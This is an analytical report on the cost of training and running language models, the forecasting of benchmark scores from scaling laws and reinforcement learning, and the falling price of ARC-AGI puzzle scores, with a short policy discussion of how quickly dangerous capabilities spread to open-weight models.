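| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | $1,400 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | $1 |

The last row can't be right, because even matching GPT-2 costs $40. A 60-fold rate may describe the first year or so after a leading model appears, when others can copy its methods and sometimes train on its answers. ImageNet training improved similarly fast in the first year of the DAWNBench contest. For a forecast of several years, a rate between 2 and 10 seems more defensible, with lower values for small models, though that still leaves a very wide range of costs.

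### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

As training gets cheaper, more groups can reach a fixed level of performance, which is the access effect described earlier. Each group can also reach a higher level than before on the same budget. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the performance effect, and it applies to the richest developers as well.

Suppose a leading developer spends $140 million on a training run and a university group can spend $140,000, a thousand times less. If chips and algorithms together cut the cost of a given level by a factor of 3.9 a year, the group can match today's leading model after

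ln(1,000) / ln(3.9) ≈ 5 years.

By then the leader's $140 million also buys about a thousand times as much effective compute as before, so the leader still has a thousand times as much as the university group. If the leader's budget grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, as such budgets have been growing, the ratio rises to more than 500,000. The university group keeps reaching levels of skill that it couldn't reach before, but on a fixed budget it falls about another half a year behind the leader every year.

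How much this matters depends on the task. Accuracy at labelling photographs has a ceiling, and once a cheap system is close to it, a richer developer has little left to gain. In a contest between opponents, such as a chess match or an attack on a well-defended network, the stronger system may still win however much the weaker one has improved. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. That gives governments and developers some time to prepare before many others have those capabilities.

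In their model, a given improvement in algorithms helps everyone equally. If the gains grow with scale, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, the leader pulls further ahead than this arithmetic implies. But the model covers groups that train their own systems, and most groups don't need to, because they can download an open-weight model or pay someone else to run one.

### What an answer costs

For most users, then, the cost that matters is the cost of running a model. The price of an answer is

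*n* × *c* × *m*

where *n* is the number of tokens the model produces, *c* is what each token costs the provider, and *m* is the provider's markup, the price divided by the cost. An *m* of 2 means the provider charges twice what it spends. This leaves out the price of reading the question, which is usually cheaper per token. Published estimates of falling prices often disagree because they measure different parts of this product.

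Epoch AI tracked the price per token, *c* × *m*, of the cheapest model that could match an older model's score. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. In March 2023, getting GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 could beat that score for 12 cents per million tokens. The fitted trend shows the price of reaching this score falling 40-fold each year.

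How fast the price fell depends heavily on which score is chosen. The slowest decline appears to be for GPT-3.5's score on a test of short programming exercises, where the price fell 27-fold in 18 months. The fastest appears to be for GPT-4o's score on the science questions, where the price fell about 60-fold in seven months. That series includes only four models, and converting a drop over such a short period into a yearly rate gives a very large number. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest declines would continue, and its data end in February 2025.

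Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run an entire benchmark by combining records of past prices with the number of tokens each model used. The five- to tenfold yearly fall given earlier is for the models that offered the best value at the time, between April 2024 and November 2025. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. The result for software engineering is much less certain than the others because it is based on 21 prices, compared with 138 for the science questions.

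The estimates also vary with the score. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A level that only the newest models can reach is expensive at first and its price has a lot of room to fall, whereas most of the easy savings have already been made at a level that small, cheap models reached long ago. This is one reason a rate measured on last year's best model shouldn't be extended over a decade.

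Counting tokens matters because models differ so much in how many they use. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on the same mathematics test. o4-mini, from April 2025, used about 43 million tokens, and the later GPT-5.2 got an equal score with about 5 million. If both had charged the same price per token, GPT-5.2 would have cost less than an eighth as much to use, but a chart of token prices would have shown no change. The chart would have shown a steep rise if GPT-5.2's tokens had cost eight times as much, even though the price of an equal score would have hardly moved.

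Price per token can also err in the other direction, making an answer look cheaper than it is, because reasoning models often write far more than the models they replace. Gundlach and colleagues think this partly explains why their estimated rates of decline are lower than some earlier estimates. They also left out the first years after ChatGPT, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and included many more models.

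Prices also include the provider's markup. To estimate how much of the decline was due to better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms lowered prices about threefold a year. They count better training data, distillation, and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token as algorithmic improvements.

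If hardware improves by 1.3 to 1.5 times a year, hardware and algorithms together give a factor of about 4 to 4.5. The rest of the five- to tenfold fall in price, a factor of roughly 1.1 to 2.6, would then come from shrinking markups. Markups can't shrink indefinitely, because a provider that charges four times its costs can cut its price at most fourfold before it loses money. Some providers may already be selling at a loss, so a low price doesn't prove that an answer takes little compute.

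### The newest models cost more to run

The best available score keeps getting more expensive, even as the price of a fixed score falls. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the newest leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Some attempts at the ARC puzzles cost thousands of dollars each, and long software tasks can also be expensive.

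For example, suppose a leading model costs $100 to run through a test this year. Next year, a customer who is happy with the same score will pay $10 to $20, while one who wants the new leading model will pay $300 to $1,800 to run the test.

If leading models become *r* times more expensive each year and the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of *g* each year, a new leader's score takes ln(*r*)/ln(*g*) years to become as cheap as the previous year's leader's was. That is about six months if *r* is 3 and *g* is 10, and almost 22 months if *r* is 18 and *g* is 5.

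Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering. The researchers suggest that better training in reasoning may have raised those scores without making each answer more expensive.

This complicates the question of when a task becomes routine. A headline score shows that a model can do the task, but perhaps at a price few would pay. The price of matching a score on an ordinary test soon falls to a level most users will accept. But if the next task needs ten times as many tokens, users must pay more or wait for the price to fall again.

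### Running last year's best model at home

Someone with a good graphics card can run a model on it instead of paying per token. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open-weight models that matched the best scores of 6 to 12 months earlier. It had earlier estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged by 5 to 22 months.

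The models in that comparison are very small. In June 2023, GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on the science questions. By August 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% with about 4 billion parameters, less than a four-hundredth as many. Developers achieve this partly by training small models on far more text than their size would normally justify, and partly by having them learn from larger models. Both methods raise the developer's training costs but make the model cheaper for users to run.

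Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, in which case their lag on real work may be longer. Its own data include an example, the small model Phi 4. In December 2024, Phi 4 scored 57.5% on the science questions, ahead of the 54% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months before. But on LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Phi 4 was rated 1258, below the 1275 of GPT-4 from June 2023. Phi 4 was therefore about six months behind on the science test but at least 18 months behind in people's votes.

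Google's Gemma 3, which also fits on one card, shows the opposite pattern. In March 2025 voters rated it higher than GPT-4o from ten months earlier, but on the science questions it was only about level with a GPT-4 version from November 2023. People may vote for a friendly, well-organised answer from a model that knows less science. The lag of 6 to 12 months summarises several tests, so a buyer could find a much shorter or longer lag for a particular job.

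Tuning models to tests also affects the price trends. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in many of Epoch AI's price series, including the one that seems to give the 900-fold rate. If its test scores overstate its general ability, those series overstate how fast useful work became cheaper. But test tuning can't explain the whole decline. When performance is judged by votes alone, the price of matching GPT-4 fell from $37.50 to 7 cents per million tokens between March 2023 and October 2024, and that series ends with a small model other than Phi 4.

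The laptop comparison in the background section shows that the models people can run at home kept improving quickly up to May 2026. It doesn't measure how far they lag behind the leading models, because those also improved over the same period.

### What the lag means for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a leading model becomes able to help an amateur break into hospital computer systems. As long as only its developer can run it, the developer can refuse such requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them or cut off their access, and they can retrain it to remove its refusals. If the lag of 6 to 12 months applied to this capability, hospitals would have that long to fix their systems before anyone with a good gaming graphics card could run a similar model.

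Waiting until attackers can train such a model would be a serious mistake. By the earlier arithmetic, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget needs about five years to build a model that matches today's best, but it can download one as soon as someone publishes it. An attacker also doesn't need to own a graphics card. The machine Karpathy used rents for $24 an hour and can run much larger open-weight models than a gaming card can.

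The delay will probably be longer for dangerous capabilities than for test scores. Small models may do well on familiar questions but badly on an attack that takes hours of planning and correcting mistakes. Such work can also take many tokens. A home computer producing 50 tokens a second needs ten days to generate 43 million, though just over a day to generate 5 million. Some kinds of harm also require materials, money or practical skill that models don't supply.

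The lag also depends on decisions by a few companies. Open-weight models trail the leaders by only months because some developers, many of them Chinese, spend large sums on training and then publish the models. If they stopped, or governments prevented them, the lag would grow even if compute kept getting cheaper. It could also shrink abruptly if someone stole a leading model's parameters or its developer published them.

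Tuning makes the benchmark lag look too short, and it could make the lag for a particular danger even shorter. An attacker with suitable data could train a small model for a single harmful task, much as developers tune theirs for a benchmark. The model might catch up with the leading models on that task while remaining far behind on everything else, so general test scores would not reveal the danger.

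Defenders can use the delay too, because the performance effect gives them access to stronger models than most attackers have. In software, they can use the newest model to find and repair flaws before cheaper models can find them. This works only if people install the repairs in time, and hospitals often run old equipment that is hard to update. A year may not be enough for other defences, such as a new vaccine or a change to a power grid.

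## Predicting a language model's test scores before it is trained

A developer about to spend $140 million on a training run wants to know beforehand what the new model will score and whether it will be dangerous. Developers can very accurately forecast a model's average error in predicting text, but it is much harder to forecast how many exam questions or programming exercises it will get right.

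### The scaling law

When a language model reads a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next: 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 0.11 if it was 90%. The average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as training compute *C* grows:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Researchers fit the constants *a*, *b* and *c* to small models. The exponent *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can predict every word of a text. If *b* were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss above *c*.

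The forecast also depends on whether developers follow the Chinchilla rule, which Zheng and colleagues summarise as growing a model and its training text at the same rate. A scaling law fitted to models that strayed far from this rule would overestimate the loss of a model that followed it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a demanding test of the law. The company fitted the law to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the fit to forecast the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and the forecast was very close.

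Loss is easy to forecast because it averages over a huge number of tokens and reflects every small improvement in the probabilities the model assigns to them. A benchmark has far fewer questions and usually marks each answer right or wrong. COPA, a test of everyday reasoning, has only 100 questions, so a score on it has a standard error of 4.8 points, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). With a standard error that large, even a perfect forecast would often appear to be off by five points.

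### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They pointed out that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, tests on small models would give no warning of them.

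Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument, a model's chance of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score leaps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, errors are independent, and the answer counts only if every step is right:

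| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A model with 50% accuracy per step would usually score zero on a test of 100 answers that each take many steps. A chart of total scores would stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the model had been improving throughout.

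The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored two exam-style benchmarks by the probability the model gave to the correct choice, which can change gradually. The scores still began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models were trained to add from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so chance partly determines whether a model of a given size succeeds at such a task.

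A smoother score is also useful only if forecasters can convert it back into the score people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that two partial-credit measures for unscrambling words tracked fully correct answers poorly, so converting back would be too noisy to help. Conversion can also magnify forecasting errors. In the table, when accuracy per step is near 95%, a one-point error in the per-step forecast becomes an error of about six points in the share of fully correct answers.

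### OpenAI's forecast of a coding score

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short exercises in the programming language Python. It used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the fraction of attempts that succeed:

−average of ln(pass rate) = *αC*⁻ᵏ

where *α* and *k* are positive constants. The logarithm removes much of the sudden jump. In the ten-step example, the pass rate is the tenth power of the accuracy per step, but its logarithm is just ten times the logarithm of that accuracy.

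Suppose the left side halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If a small model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute would solve it in about 3%, 18% and 42%. Predicting this jump requires measuring the 0.1% rate, which takes thousands of attempts at the same problem.

OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than predicted. The method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, so it can't forecast an ability that the small models lack.

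The report also gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task that is hard to predict. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. Paying $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 is a good bet even if the person loses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in the worked examples the model sees first, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so it may learn to judge by the outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier trend would have given a badly wrong forecast, though OpenAI doesn't list a registered forecast for this task, so this isn't a failed prediction.

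### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though a model needs only to give the right answer more probability than the others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the difficulty to the probability the model assigns to the wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It chooses correctly if the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrongly if they get 45%, 15% and 10%, even though its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change with scale. They needn't all fall, since a larger model may learn that one wrong answer is a common misconception and give it more probability than a smaller model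 did.

### How many tasks follow a simple trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate or showed no trend.

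Small changes in the set-up also affected results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In some comparisons, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which training dataset looked better. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may solve some of these problems, and their count comes from one set of existing experiments, so the 39% figure shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of language models.

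Later work is more encouraging about predicting average scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a single curve relates loss to benchmark results for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. But it averaged accuracy over five tests, which can hide irregular results on any one of them. For harder tests, where small models score close to zero, it replaced accuracy with a measure of how well models predicted the text of the correct answer.

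*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this dispute and cites evidence that loss tracks ability well as long as the training data stays the same. Loss is therefore most useful to a developer scaling up an existing recipe, and much less useful for comparing rival companies' models, which learn from different data. Better scoring removes only some of the irregularity in test scores.

### Better ways to forecast a score

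One approach predicts scores using models that already exist. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto inferred a few underlying abilities from models' benchmark scores and used them to link compute to performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score a developer can realistically reach after refining a model whose initial training used a given amount of compute. It fits this limit to earlier generations of models and checks it against later ones. This approach takes little compute, but a new training method can change the limit.

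A developer can instead train a "ladder" of small models to learn how a model's size and amount of training text predict its loss on a task, and how that loss predicts its score. In 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues used this method to predict the accuracy of two larger models on four multiple-choice tests to within two points. The ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the larger models.

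Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed using fine-tuning to predict abilities that small models don't yet show. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary ones, which can help predict the size at which ordinary models will succeed. In some cases, the researchers could tell whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability. OpenAI's forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but its method needed small models that could already solve the problems.

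*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts test scores from measures of how a model handles expert solutions to the task, rather than from its loss on general text. It fits curves to the first 80,000 steps of training and extends them to step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far. These forecasts were typically off by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, all the curves fitted the early results well, but the one based on loss later missed by about nine points, so a good early fit is weak evidence that a forecast will hold.

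### A common scale for benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because weak models score near zero and strong ones soon get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on one scale so that they could follow progress for longer. They predict a model's score as

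1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*x* − *d*)))

where *x* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which implies a WinoGrande score of 83%, while OpenAI reported 87.5%. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the scale accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

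The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate it would reach about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. An early check against later results requires converting units, because Epoch AI now publishes the scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One old unit equals about 24 points on the new scale, so the trend is a rise of about 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, this implies a best score of 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166.

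Ten months is a short test, though, and no major change in training methods disrupted the trend in that time. When Ho and colleagues repeated their forecast using only data from before September 2024, it was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. Epoch AI finds that progress became almost twice as fast from April 2024.

This forecast is based on the date, and forecasts based on compute are less certain. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the training compute raised capability by between 0.28 and 0.46 units. At the average of 0.39, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute accounts for about half of the yearly rise in capability, and better methods account for most of the rest. A forecast based only on a future model's compute could easily be off by a year's progress.

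The scale is also less reliable for the hardest benchmarks, which are often the ones people most want to forecast. Few models have scored well on them, so their difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues suspect they have overestimated it. A single number for capability also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images.

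### After reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Developers don't use RL to improve text prediction, so researchers have looked for other scaling laws to describe it.

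Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of mathematics problems a model solves:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

Here *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the RL compute, *M* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Their own recipe has a *B* of about 2, so using twice *M* achieves 80% of the possible gain. They used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its results up to 100,000, and the later results followed the curve closely. They estimated from three repeated runs that the ceiling has a margin of error of two percentage points. The forecast let them compare methods early, which is useful because some methods that led at first had lower ceilings.

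Doubling the compute is a much smaller extrapolation than the factor of 10,000 in OpenAI's loss forecast. The researchers also tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from its training collection. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting and tried other tests. Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

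They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. Later, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Early results were therefore not enough to choose between the formulas, and their predictions would differ more over a longer forecast.

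Text-prediction loss can still help predict how well a model will perform after RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Models with a lower loss after pretraining solved more puzzles after RL. The rank correlation rose from 0.93 with little RL to 0.99 with much more. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in versions of a one-billion-parameter language model trained on different amounts of mathematical text. But all the models in each comparison learned from the same kind of data with the same recipe, and loss predicts performance best under those conditions.

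Other measurements may help when the data or training recipe changes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models that solved more problems within several attempts before RL generally did better after it. But according to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a high ordinary test score after fine-tuning on worked solutions doesn't reliably predict a large gain from RL, partly because such scores can favour models trained on simple or repetitive examples.

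Qu (2026) suggests in *Primitives and Paths* that repeated attempts matter because RL can reward a complete solution only if the model sometimes produces one. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training, the model saw each problem about twice and made 16 attempts each time. With that many attempts, a model that solves a problem once in five attempts on average would almost certainly produce a success to learn from, while one that solves it once in 100,000 would have about a one in 3,000 chance.

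Qu tested this on three small language models with artificial tasks that combined several simple skills. Some models had mastered every skill separately but never produced a full solution, and RL did not improve them. After a modest amount of training on examples that combined the skills, RL produced large gains. A small change in training data can therefore determine whether a large amount of RL compute improves a model, and a forecast based on compute alone would not account for this.

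## ARC puzzles: three rounds of expensive firsts and cheap repeats

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes what each run cost as well as its score. Most benchmarks record only the score. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first version in 2019 to test whether a program can learn a new rule from a few examples. Harder versions followed in March 2025 and March 2026. On each version, the first high score was expensive, and far cheaper systems soon matched it or came close.

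### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells wide and 30 high. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, requires no language or factual knowledge, and allows two tries (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a puzzle with two example pairs. The first grid in each pair contains red lines, and the second has a cyan diamond drawn symmetrically around each line. The solver has to notice that each line is its diamond's axis, then draw diamonds around the lines in the test grid. If a diamond narrows by one cell at each end with every row, a line of six cells needs a row of four and then a row of two on each side.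 An answer scores zero if any cell is wrong.

Version 2 keeps this format, but its rules combine an average of 2.7 steps instead of 1.3. People spend about 30 seconds on a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds on a version 2 puzzle, according to the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions.

ARC Prize gives the human score on version 2 as 100%, which means at least two people solved each puzzle. The average tester solved 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 puzzles in the set used to score AI systems.

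### Version 1: the price of o3

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 preview scored 75.7% on version 1 with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now lists the cost of these runs as about $27 and $4,560 a puzzle.

Those prices are estimates. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so ARC Prize had to use other models' prices per token. An earlier paper, *ARC-AGI-2*, put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 a puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the current figures.

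One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the old token price. It lists a run on 400 public puzzles at $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At $80 per million tokens, that run would cost about $22 a puzzle instead of $167. At $600 per million, the run with 1,024 attempts would cost $34,000 a puzzle. So the starting price of any trend that begins with o3 is uncertain by a factor of more than seven.

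The table tracks both versions. The prices for GPT-5.2 Pro, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Deep Think come from the 2026 survey, and the last row comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7%, $27 | |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5%, $4,560 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5%, $11.64 | 54.2%, $15.72 |
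| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0%, $1.88 | 68.8%, $3.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0%, $7.17 | 84.6%, $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0%, $0.02 | 61.4%, $0.04 |

ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 for each version 1 puzzle. For half a minute's work that is $600 an hour, so most of the money must have been for turning up. At $30 an hour, 30 seconds of work costs 25 cents. Opus 4.6 is cheaper than the $5 payment but not the 25-cent estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 84.7% at 17 cents a puzzle, is cheaper than both.

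### Where the 390-fold fall came from

Between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the price of scoring around 90% fell about 390-fold in a year. Chips improve about 1.5-fold a year, so they explain very little of this drop. Vahdati and colleagues think most of it came from making fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle.

The o3 figures partly support them. Cutting o3's attempts from 1,024 to six made it 170 times cheaper. GPT-5.2 Pro was 2.3 times cheaper still, or about 390 times cheaper than o3 with 1,024 attempts. But o3 scored 12 points lower with six attempts, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than that six-attempt run. Developers could drop the extra attempts without losing accuracy only because the model had improved.

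The extra attempts were also a very inefficient way to raise the score, gaining o3 about 5 points for each tenfold increase in cost. Across the systems in the survey, a tenfold increase went with about 15 points. A trend that starts from the 1,024-attempt run therefore starts from an unusually inefficient run. Developers also can't repeat the saving from cutting 1,024 attempts to six, because they can cut only five more.

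Prices fell even faster afterwards. Extending the 390-fold yearly rate from GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 gives about 25 cents by the end of July 2026, while using only the remaining factor of 2.3 a year gives nearly $7. DeepSeek's open-weight model cost 2 cents, for a score 1.5 points lower. Both forecasts would have been too high because the later fall had different causes.

One likely cause is training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although that numbering wasn't in the prompt. A model trained this way needs less reasoning per puzzle, but the price per puzzle doesn't show what the training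 cost.

The computing power a puzzle takes also depends heavily on how long the model reasons. On one version 1 puzzle that both models solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, according to Chollet and colleagues.

### Version 2: from $15.72 to a few cents

In late 2025, higher scores on version 2 were expensive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. The company Poetiq built a system around it that repeatedly checked and revised its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro reached the same level for $15.72.

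By the end of July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for 4 cents. The cost had fallen again, by about 390-fold, this time in under eight months and from a starting price that wasn't inflated by a 1,024-attempt run.

Higher scores became cheap too. In February, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle, though ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that some costs are provisional because they apply Gemini 3 Pro's price to a model that Google had not yet released. In December, four teams passed 85% in a contest whose programs had to run offline, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize gives the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or at most 42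 cents each. On that budget, the price of scoring about 85% fell at least 30-fold in ten months.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains how one contest system runs on so little hardware. It starts from an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, removes some of its parts, stores many of the remaining numbers in three bits each, and retrains the model to limit the damage. Several copies then write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another step revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours. Frieder credits many separate improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

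In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering could close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take "fundamental science and new ideas". Engineering seems to have been enough if efficiency means dollars per puzzle, but their view holds up better if it also covers how many examples a system needs. The winners of the 2025 contest generated more than 100,000 practice puzzles, while people can manage with the two or three examples they are shown.

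### Version 3: games without instructions

In version 3 the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many moves the player makes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap for beating people by a wide margin. An AI that takes twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

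When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the 55 games ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

Some of the early failures came from the way ARC Prize connected the models to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard interface discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead. On the easier public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

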